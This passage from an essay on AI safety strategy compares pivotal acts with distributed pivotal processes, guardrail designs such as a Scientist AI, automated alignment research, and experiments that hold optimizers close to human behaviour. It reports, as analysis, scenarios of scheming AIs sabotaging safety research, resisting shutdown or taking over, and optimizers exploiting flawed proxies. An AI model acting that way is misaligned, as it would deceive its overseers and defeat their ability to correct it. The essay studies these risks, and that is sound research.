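In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would represent uncertainty. For example, if several theories fit the data but disagree about whether a chemical is toxic, the system should give a probability that reflects the disagreement instead of picking the most popular answer.

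Researchers could use a Scientist AI to speed up science or design safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems, much like the gatekeeper in the Safeguarded AI programme. Whenever an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

This design is supposed to be safe because the system has no goals. It doesn't keep the system close to human behaviour, and the system's reasoning could be very alien. People could check its probabilities against known outcomes, since about one in a hundred of the events it gives a 1 per cent chance should happen. But they would need millions of cases to test an estimate of one in a million, and they can't collect such a record for global catastrophes.

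Anyone could also build an agent around the system by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve some goal and then taking that action. The design can't prevent someone from doing this deliberately, though it might keep developers from creating an agent by accident. Yudkowsky's argument that danger comes from the plan itself would apply to each answer. Even an honest forecast can affect what it predicts. For example, a warning that a bank will fail can help cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money.

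A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would change the strategic situation only if developers everywhere used it. It could also change the situation as a research tool, by discovering how to build safe, powerful AI, but people would then have to check that discovery. The 2025 proposal presented a design and arguments for it, but did not include a system strong enough to test whether a very capable predictor would stay free of goals.

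### The candidates compared

The table marks as conjecture any answer that rests on reasoning about systems or agreements that don't yet exist.

| Candidate | Distance from human behaviour | Can people check the output? | Would success change the strategic situation? | Critics' main reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | None once running, but building the scanner may take very strong optimization (conjecture) | Partly, by comparing a copy with the original (conjecture) | Yes, if thinking time is what alignment research lacks most (conjecture) | The scans might lead to dangerous brain-like AI first |
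| Intelligence enhancement | Small for genetic research, unknown for treating adults | Partly, through slow trials that may miss changes in character | Yes, if the gains are large and arrive in time (conjecture) | It takes too long and may help reckless projects equally |
| Narrow scientific design | Small to very large, depending on the design | Often for familiar engineering, poorly for new molecules | Only if it designs something decisive (conjecture) | People can't foresee what a truly new design will do |
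| Verified software and hardware | Possibly large during the search for a proof, but this doesn't affect the proof's validity | Yes, relative to the specification and assumptions | Yes, if all advanced chips require proofs (conjecture) | Governments won't agree, and specifications leave things out |
| Drexler's AI services | Possibly large within each task | Varies by service | Only through the tasks people use them for (conjecture) | Others can use the same services to build agents |
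| Bounded AI | Large in a few abilities and small in the rest (conjecture) | Yes, in fields that people understand well | Only if it persuades developers to stop racing (conjecture) | The safe zone may not exist or may not last |
| Scientist AI | Possibly large, with safety depending on the absence of goals (conjecture) | Partly, by comparing forecasts with outcomes | Only with wide use or a major safety discovery (conjecture) | Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent |

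## Whether many modest contributions could replace one decisive act

Most of these candidates would change the strategic situation only if many governments and companies cooperated. That raises a more basic doubt about premise 1, the claim that avoiding catastrophe requires completing one very large task. If many smaller contributions could together achieve the same result, it would matter much less that no limited system could achieve it alone.

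### Pivotal processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that humanity has to change course to be safe, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he opposes relying on a single person, institution or AI system to make the whole change. He calls the safer state of the world a pivotal outcome. In a pivotal act, one institution imposes that outcome on everyone else, while in a pivotal process, several states and companies each bring about part of it.

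Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much harder to break into, and a network of emitters can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters while various governments install them on their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume that this outcome would be enough, because his subject is how people might reach it. He doesn't predict that a shared process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer, because it changes the world a piece at a time, and more practical, because nobody has to fear that one laboratory is about to transform the world by force.

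Critch quotes Yudkowsky's passage on pivotal weak acts, agrees with it, and takes it as a reason for no single group to attempt a pivotal act. He therefore accepts something close to premise 2 for single acts, but rejects premise 1.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software to make it secure enough, who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other readers argued about whether anyone could protect such a system from attack. A simple device with fixed code and very few inputs can be almost impossible to hack, but a program that recognizes rogue AIs would have to process complicated data and accept updates. False alarms would also be a problem, especially if the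 suspicious computer was in another country.

Dividing the work among fifty institutions doesn't make the whole job easier. If the immune system needs software that no human team could write, an AI still has to write it. But division can reduce what any one system has to do. As with a task of many steps, the risk then stays modest unless the danger comes from how the parts combine.

### The cost of planning a unilateral act

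In an earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that planning to shut down every rival does harm even if nobody carries out the plan. He imagines a laboratory that intends to do this with AGI, through hacking, physical sabotage, propaganda or threats. It would need staff who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would be reluctant to work with it, and its own staff would begin to distrust one another as it grew. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rivals would learn of the plan from former employees and race harder because they feared for their own safety.

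Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. They reasoned that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AGI. Critch accepts these premises, except that he would say "the world", not the first group, lets the other projects continue. He thinks the conclusion assumes that the group has to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who could help regulate the technology. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this.

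One critic responded by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. Governments still haven't banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and many alarming demonstrations. The critic expected AI to be harder to restrict because its worst dangers are harder to see and there is far more money in it. The critic also thought that aiming for a unilateral act makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, which would outweigh all the drawbacks Critch describes.

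No calculation supported that estimate, and another commenter gave a good reason to doubt it. A laboratory that melted the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government on Earth. Governments would attack the laboratory and rebuild the chip factories, so the laboratory's AI would have to defeat their armed forces and then more or less govern the world. Acting alone therefore avoids the need for agreement but greatly increases P, the amount of optimization the task requires.

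### Three ways early systems could help

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that persuading everyone not to build them looks like a difficult policy problem. But he finds the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned systems could greatly reduce the danger without any particular act being pivotal, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

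A rogue AI released today might find millions of computers with security faults and many unnoticed ways to make money. If well-behaved systems have already repaired the faults and taken the profits, a rogue AI has much less to exploit. Each repair is a small contribution, but together they raise S, the amount of optimization at which a system becomes dangerous. This depends on the defending systems being nearly as capable as the rogue one, because they can't repair faults they can't find.

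Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order of events. He expects AI systems to improve themselves by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. He expects them to make small contributions, such as proposing ideas and spotting problems, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

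That weakens the fear that self-improving AI will leave safety work far behind, but it doesn't show that safety work will finish in time. If alignment needs another ten years of work at the present pace and dangerous AI is five years away, doubling the speed of both still leaves alignment two and a half years late. Safety research has to speed up more than capabilities research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that it will, because developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue or chip production and can recover from mistakes, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. Christiano grants that AI's help doesn't eliminate the problem.

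He replies to Yudkowsky's point that nobody can practise a decisive task by saying that developers would train systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine their abilities in large projects. These projects would involve many people at first and fewer later. He also questions whether a system excellent at research must be excellent at manipulation. He thinks its research ability could well come first, because people might train it mainly for research and give it research tools and AI colleagues.

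Even if many modest contributions could replace one decisive act, developers might not stop at the systems that make those contributions. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* attributes much of the disagreement to how hard it is to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet far more competent than people. Progress could be gradual and predictable up to that point and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

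Christiano's last objection is that a laboratory strong enough to force the whole world to limit computer chips would also be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Winning such a limit through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival would suggest.

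### The case for resilience

Some people reject premise 1 because they doubt that AI will produce the kind of emergency it describes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to meet catastrophic risks mainly with resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. In his slides on the work, Narayanan says that AI will have its transformative effects "over decades" and that preparation for catastrophic risks is "on track", though work remains.

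Resilience is made up of modest contributions almost by definition. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week, a bank that can reverse fraudulent payments and a laboratory that checks who is ordering DNA each make some disaster less likely or less severe, though none of these is a pivotal act. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, a pivotal act would do harm, perhaps by causing a war or a dictatorship, and bring no benefit.

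The weakness of this view is that people can recover from a disaster only if some of them survive it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Somebody could accept their median and still see a 10 per cent chance of a future in which a single failure is final, where resilience may not be enough. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to an earlier step. In its author's reading, Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from this that it is normal, but effects that arrive gradually at first needn't continue that way.

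Yet the same critic thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. On the critic's view, AI isn't normal, so defences have to keep improving as adversaries improve their attacks. Unlike a drastic unilateral act, which is worthwhile only if AI isn't normal, better computer security and disease surveillance are worthwhile either way. The recommendation to promote the spread of AI through the economy is harder to justify on both views, because it would spread useful defences but also put capable systems in more hands.

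### The reply from numbers

Christiano expects early systems to be fast and cheap, and he thinks these advantages could transform the world well before the systems understand much that people don't. He originally claimed that such systems would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete while still being worse than people in many ways. He withdrew that claim after a reader questioned it, but he still thinks the systems' contribution could be large compared with people's.

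Imagine an AI that does alignment research about as well as a competent human researcher and no better. Its developer runs 10,000 copies, each at ten times human speed. In one calendar year they do

10,000 × 10 = 100,000 researcher-years of work.

A field of 1,000 people would need a century to do the same amount of work. A reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* hoped that thousands of fast brain emulations could do something similar, but this approach doesn't require scanning a brain.

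No single output needs to be better than good human work. If an ordinary researcher makes an extremely important discovery once in 20,000 years of work, AI copies that together do 100,000 years of work each year should make about five such discoveries a year, even if each copy only imitates a competent person. This is a serious problem for the anchoring version of the argument, because rare results turn up with enough attempts.

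Many fast copies of a modest system, like fast brain emulations, are much less of a problem for the version of the argument about systems that are safe because they are weak, since so many fast copies would hardly be passively safe.

#### Serial steps and experiments

Some work can't proceed in parallel, however many researchers there are. Suppose solving alignment takes 50,000 researcher-years, which the 10,000 copies, working at ten times human speed, could supply in six months. But part of the work is a series of ideas that build on one another, and one person would need 20 years to think them through in order. At ten times human speed, that takes two years. If the ideas also depend on experiments that take three years to run, the project lasts at least five years, and a million copies would hardly finish it sooner. Yudkowsky expects at most two years between the first AGI and the point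 where too many groups can destroy the world, so on these numbers the copies would finish too late.

How much limited computing power would slow alignment research depends on the experiments. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study. They can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings at the speed of a computer, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Alignment experiments also often need much less computing power than experiments on capabilities. But if the standard way of training large models turned out to produce models that secretly work against their developers, researchers might have to repeat that training in many variations, which would quickly use a lot of computing power. Copies of an AI researcher need chips to run on, so every extra copy leaves less computing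 power for experiments.

#### Selecting among 100,000 outputs

Suppose 100,000 researcher-years yield one result each, and five of those results are important. Somebody has to find those five, so the optimization moves from the researchers to whoever ranks their results. Choosing the best of 100,000 results applies about 17 bits of selection (log2(100,000)), even though every result came from a system that was only imitating competent work.

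Reviewers may choose a result that only looks important. If one result in 10,000 contains a mistake that makes it look like a major discovery, a year's work includes about ten false discoveries and five real ones. Reviewers who can't tell them apart will pick a real one a third of the time. Ten times as many copies of the researcher would produce 100 false discoveries and 50 real ones, so the reviewers' chances would stay the same, but a test that exposes nine out of ten false discoveries would raise their chances to five in six.

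The quantilizer guarantee leads to the same conclusion. Assume that one result in 10,000 is a false solution to alignment and that relying on one would be catastrophic. If people accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the guarantee covers only 6.6 bits of optimization. Human scientific fields select just as strongly when 100,000 people rally around one idea, and they often avoid the consequences because later experiments expose the mistake. That safeguard fails if the first real test of an alignment method is a superintelligence.

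The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would catch fewer of each other's errors than a group of different people would. Favourable reviews from a thousand copies may therefore be little better evidence than a favourable review from one. If the model would sabotage safety research whenever it expected to get away with it, all 10,000 copies would do so.

But much useful work doesn't require anyone to pick the best result. If the copies spend the year finding and repairing security faults, each repair is valuable on its own and reviewers can test it separately. The reply from numbers is therefore stronger for small repairs that remove opportunities for a rogue AI than for a search for one theoretical breakthrough.

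### The least careful developer

Yudkowsky's main objection to modest contributions is that they don't stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. In the passage Critch quotes, his example is a language model that posts well-sourced scientific arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He says this would be "cool" but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source project might still destroy the world within a year.

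MIRI estimates that five other developers will catch up with the leader. If each of the six has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 26 per cent. If new safety research cuts the risk to 2 per cent for any developer who uses it, and five of them do, that chance rises to 72 per cent. This is a large improvement, and the research achieves it without stopping any developer. But if the sixth developer is reckless enough to have a 90 per cent risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 10 per cent, however careful the others are.

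Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore decisive only if the worst developer is far worse than the rest and nobody can reduce the harm it does. Christiano rejects the second condition. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will already have radically advanced research, unless they have killed everyone in some more ordinary way. A reckless developer's AI would have to get past those other systems, so the risk from it might fall from 90 per cent to 20 even if the developer took no precautions. Nobody knows whether defenders could do that well. Attackers need only one weakness that the defenders missed, but defenders might have many more systems and a head start.

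### Is an AI that can solve alignment already dangerous?

The other common counter-reply is that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the answer to "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" is no. They address this question in Chapter 11 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*.

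Their reasons come from the book's central argument, which Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), restates in four steps:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI with these drives could take over the world and get what it wants.
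4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence this way, that is what will happen.

In chapter 5, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, so it could always do slightly better by using a little more matter and energy.

As stated, the argument is about superintelligence. It applies to the 10,000 competent researchers only if ordinary research ability comes with the power to take over, or if ordinary researchers couldn't solve the problem.

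#### Carlsmith on automated research

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He aims for what Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could continue to supervise it. Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, so anyone who thinks humans could eventually build that superintelligence themselves should prefer to start with the MVP.

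He expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, somebody would probably have a good enough AI researcher for at least some time before humans lost control. His plan depends on the two abilities arriving in that order, but the gap between them is unknown and could be as short as a month.

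Carlsmith worries a great deal about evaluation. He thinks people judge research reliably when it improves a clear metric, and fairly reliably when they can test it by experiment or mathematical proof. They have a much poorer record with conceptual work such as philosophy and futurism, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. A lot of alignment research is experimental, so he would automate that part first and use it to find better ways to check the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reach the same results.

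Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that even AI agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because alignment research contains many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. These assessments would be the false discoveries in the example above. Trials of automated research can show how often such errors occur on small problems, but the most important errors are those reviewers don't recognize.

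Deliberate sabotage would be worse, since checks that catch honest mistakes may miss it. A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could plant flaws in its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that schemers won't arise by default or that researchers will detect them. He thinks it's possible to get good research out of schemers anyway, but finds the prospect frightening. He also has no clever solution if time runs short. Developers would have to slow down long enough to finish the research, which again raises the problem of the least careful developer.

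#### Alien motives and safe behaviour

In his later essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that AI motives will be somewhat alien, and that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values would ruin the future. He argues that the AIs doing the research need to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, including opportunities to resist shutdown, but don't need values that anyone would be happy to see optimized to the limit. He compares them to image classifiers, which often recognize pictures in inhuman ways and make mistakes no person would make, but are reliable enough for real use.

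The motives he has in mind apply to actions, not long-term results. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will refuse even if refusing means telling five lies later. Similarly, an AI could obey an order to shut down even though it then can't obey any later ones. An AI might well have some desire that more power would help satisfy. It still wouldn't attempt a takeover if its reluctance to break rules and its fear of failure were strong enough, especially if people had blocked the easy routes. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, which is less plausible for a system of middling ability than for a superintelligence.

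Carlsmith argues that some AIs will have to pursue long-term results because people will ask them to, and that such an AI may look for a harmful strategy that its rules don't forbid. He adds that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict its behavior in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power. If people have to do this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

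Carlsmith's answer also changes what keeps the system safe. A researcher that could take over but declines to is safe partly because of its motives, not only because of limits on its strength or options. The original argument never ruled out a strong system with the right motives. He claims that the motives don't have to be nearly as right as Yudkowsky and Soares think, provided that the system is only moderately capable and people continue to restrict what it can do.

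## Experiments with optimizers held close to human behaviour

Many of the proposals so far need a system that does much better than an ordinary person while staying close to what people do. Researchers have measured how much better such systems get in simulated control tasks and board games, and with language models. Nearly all of these tasks have a clear score, and success at any of them wouldn't change who can build dangerous AI, so the experiments can't locate P or S. But they show how fast performance improves as a system moves away from its base distribution, and how well various limits keep it close.

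### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks that each had a true goal and a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and travel forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, while the true goal included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

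Full optimizers exploited all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish line, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

Carey built the quantilizers from 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. He ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction q. He plotted settings from q = 0.5 (one bit of optimization) to q = 0.01 (6.6 bits).

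The quantilizers did better than the full optimizers on the true goal in all three tasks. However, only the q = 0.01 setting in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, in which a network copies all the attempts. The milder Hopper settings did about as well as imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

In Hopper, selection worked as its supporters hope. Human attempts that leaned further forward tended to go better, so copying the top 1 per cent by lean meant copying good runs. The correlation no longer held only at the extreme angles that the full optimizer found.

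Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks for which Carey's theorems give a useful guarantee, yet quantilizers lost to imitation there. A shortage of data may explain this. One per cent of the 380 games is about four, whereas one per cent of the Hopper attempts is 38. A network trained on four games will probably play badly even if all four were excellent. Carey also notes that his programs were trained on only a sample of human behaviour and only approximated a true quantilizer.

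The number of recorded attempts also limits how much selection is possible. Picking the best of 3,835 attempts takes 11.9 bits of selection, and a better ranking of the same recordings cannot add more. A model that generates new human-like behaviour removes this limit, as long as it actually behaves like people.

### Anchored search in chess and Go

Models that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of Maia, a chess program trained on about 10 million games in each of several rating bands. The version that copies players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their average level except in very fast games. Players at that level look ahead before they move, but the network copies their moves without looking ahead.

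Jacob and colleagues added a short search that simulates 50 lines of play per move. It favours moves that seem to lead to a win, but also moves to which the human model gives a high probability. The search approximately maximizes the expected result minus a penalty for departing from human play, and the designers choose the penalty's weight.

With a suitable penalty for departing from human play, search made the programs both stronger and better at predicting human moves. In chess, it raised the share of moves by 1900-rated players that the program predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. In Go, with a model trained on about 73,000 professional games, the share rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. The programs with search also won more than 85 per cent of their games against the same models without it. With a weaker penalty, prediction fell to 52.4 per cent in chess and 57.1 per cent in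 Go, below the level of imitation alone.

Strength and human-likeness improve together at first, presumably because good human players search too, and then begin to conflict. The programs in this experiment didn't play against people, so the results aren't evidence that an anchored program can surpass the best human players while still playing like a human.

The number of bits of optimization depends on whether one counts outcomes or moves. A win against an equal opponent takes one bit, because ordinary play would win half the time. But if search doubles the probability of the best move at each of 40 turns, it adds one bit per turn, or 40 bits in total. A quantilizer's bits can add up across separate steps in the same way.

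#### Move 37

AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also used a model of human play to guide its search, but it searched much harder. The move it played as move 37 of the second game reportedly had a chance of about 1 in 10,000 under that model. Choosing such a move takes about 13 bits of optimization relative to human play. It takes only 8.3 bits relative to random play, because 36 stones were already on the board and a player choosing at random would pick that point about once in 325 tries. Experts were apparently less likely to play the move than a random player because of their habits.

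A quantilizer that ranked this move first would always play it only if q were 1/10,000 or less. With q = 0.01, it would play the move one time in a hundred.

Move 37 also shows how a program's anchor to human play can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. In the kind of search that Jacob and colleagues describe, the human model mainly determines which moves the program explores first. As the search continues, the program relies more on its estimate of each move's value and less on the human model. Running the same settings on faster computers therefore produces play that departs further from human play.

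AlphaZero, a successor, used no human games. According to Jacob and colleagues, programs of this kind play at a superhuman level, often in ways that people find hard to understand even when they can query the program's analysis move by move. This is good evidence that the best solution to a hard task can be far from anything people do, which supports premise 2. It isn't evidence for or against premise 3, because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so AlphaZero's proxy had no mistakes to exploit and departing from human behaviour had no downside.

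### Diplomacy and the value of human conventions

An optimizer that departs from human behaviour can do worse when its success depends on other people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player can hardly win without some cooperation from others. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

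Jacob and colleagues built a Diplomacy player that maximizes

expected score − λ × KL divergence from human play.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the moves the system makes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the system is to make each move than the human model is. A large λ keeps the system close to human play. With λ = 0.1, the player predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as imitation. With a weaker anchor, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher than search without an anchor and predicted human moves about 6 per cent better.

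Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, went further by training AI players through self-play while penalizing departures from human play. They entered two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI player and six humans, who knew an AI was present but not which player it was.

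Among participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. They scored 27 and 26 per cent on average, compared with an equal share of 14.3 per cent. DORA, a program trained only on games against itself, scored 13 per cent and came 32nd out of 43. The same approach had reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs to cooperate. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

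The margins of error are wide. The best human player averaged 25 per cent, give or take 6 points, so the tournament shows that Diplodocus played at an expert level but not that it was better than the best human players.

The anchor on Diplodocus's own moves was also very weak. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the average divergence from human play can't exceed the highest possible reward divided by λ. If the highest reward is 1, λ = 0.1 allows about 14 bits per turn. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chose its moves with λ = 0.0001, which allows about 14,000 bits, so the bound doesn't guarantee human-like play. It used much stronger anchors when it predicted what the other players would do. Its advantage seems to have come largely from predicting people well, and much less from having to act like them.

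Training against human-like partners also mattered. In a separate comparison, where each program played against a mixed pool of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent. A program that started from the same kind of human imitation but then trained without an anchor scored 15 per cent.

These results are encouraging for decisive tasks that depend on agreement, such as getting two governments to accept the same inspection system, because staying close to human conventions may help an AI succeed. But a system that predicts people well and faces few limits on its own actions would also be well placed to manipulate them, which could do more harm in the real world than in a game of Diplomacy.

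### Does training select abilities or add them?

A pretrained language model, or base model, has learned to predict mostly human-written text. It is the closest existing thing to the base distribution in the quantilizer proposals. Developers then improve it through reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model attempts math or programming problems, a simple program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

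If this training only selects among behaviours the base model already has, the trained models are prior-anchored optimizers, and their improvement shows how much a few bits of selection can achieve. If it adds new abilities, what people write is a poorer guide to what the trained model will do.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and then overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds.

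One test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems from a set called Omni-MATH. Training raised its success rate on new problems from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent with a single attempt. But with 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1 per cent of the problems at least once, and the trained model only 63.9 per cent. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model eventually solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23.

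Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 especially hard problems from another set and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. The general pattern had exceptions. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved. On MATH500, an easier mathematics set, models trained with several of the methods remained slightly ahead of the base model even with 256 attempts.

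#### The same results in bits

If every problem had the average success rate, raising that rate from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent would take log2(28.3/10.2), or about 1.5 bits. A quantilizer that always ranked right answers above wrong ones could then match this increase with a q of about 0.36.

Picking the best of 256 attempts by the base model applies up to 8 bits of selection and, with a perfect checker, would solve 69.1 per cent of the problems. Reinforcement learning therefore achieved only a modest part of what this selection could, although the trained model needs only one attempt and no answer key.

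Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got most of the benefit of training without doing any. They raised the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Their program writes part of an answer, returns to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions, without ever checking whether an answer is correct.

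In the table, the Qwen2.5-7B results come from Yue and colleagues, and the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, come from Karan and Du. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model and test | Method | Success before | Success after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH (new problems) | Reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 28.3% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH (training problems) | Reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 42.5% | 2.1 |
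| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Reinforcement learning | 34.5% | 76.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 78.5% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Sampling alone | 49.6% | 74.8% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Sampling alone | 32.9% | 57.3% | 0.8 |

These are surprisingly small amounts of optimization for such large improvements, but averages understate the gains on hard problems. Suppose training raises the success rate from 50 to 100 per cent on half the problems, and from 0.1 to 20 per cent on the other half. The average success rate rises by about 1.3 bits, although the rate on the harder half rises by 7.6. The harder problems are the better comparison for a decisive task, since the argument assumes that ordinary attempts at such a task almost always fail.

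Sampling alone takes almost nine times as much text to produce each answer, and some of the comparisons overstate its advantage. For example, one of the trained models it beat had dropped from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent on programming during its mathematics training. About three-quarters of the improvement on MATH500 came from a simpler change that makes the model less random at each word.

Karan and Du's method pushes the model towards its most typical answers, whereas a quantilizer searches for plans that are both good and rare. The method makes rare plans rarer, including rare catastrophes and breakthroughs. Its success suggests that many wrong answers on these tests are departures from what the model would usually write. A task that people almost never accomplish is different, because its solution isn't the typical answer.

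### Evidence that training adds something new

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might get past the base model's limits. Others have since tried all of these, with mixed results.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards. Scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. These averages don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Training anchored the model by penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version. If the limit is two bits per stage and developers reset the reference after each stage, a model can move 20 bits in ten stages without breaking the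 limit.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges Yue and colleagues' interpretation of their results. Continuing to train a model on problems it can already solve makes its answers less varied, which lowers its score with many attempts even if it has also learned something. To separate the two effects, the researchers picked out problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, and found that a noticeable fraction became solvable during training. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model beat the base model with 256 attempts too.

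A model's starting point also seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable if it had first studied worked solutions to the training questions. When the same model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, it improved whether it had one attempt at a question or 32. The researchers suggest that a model that has already seen the solutions gains less from discovering others.

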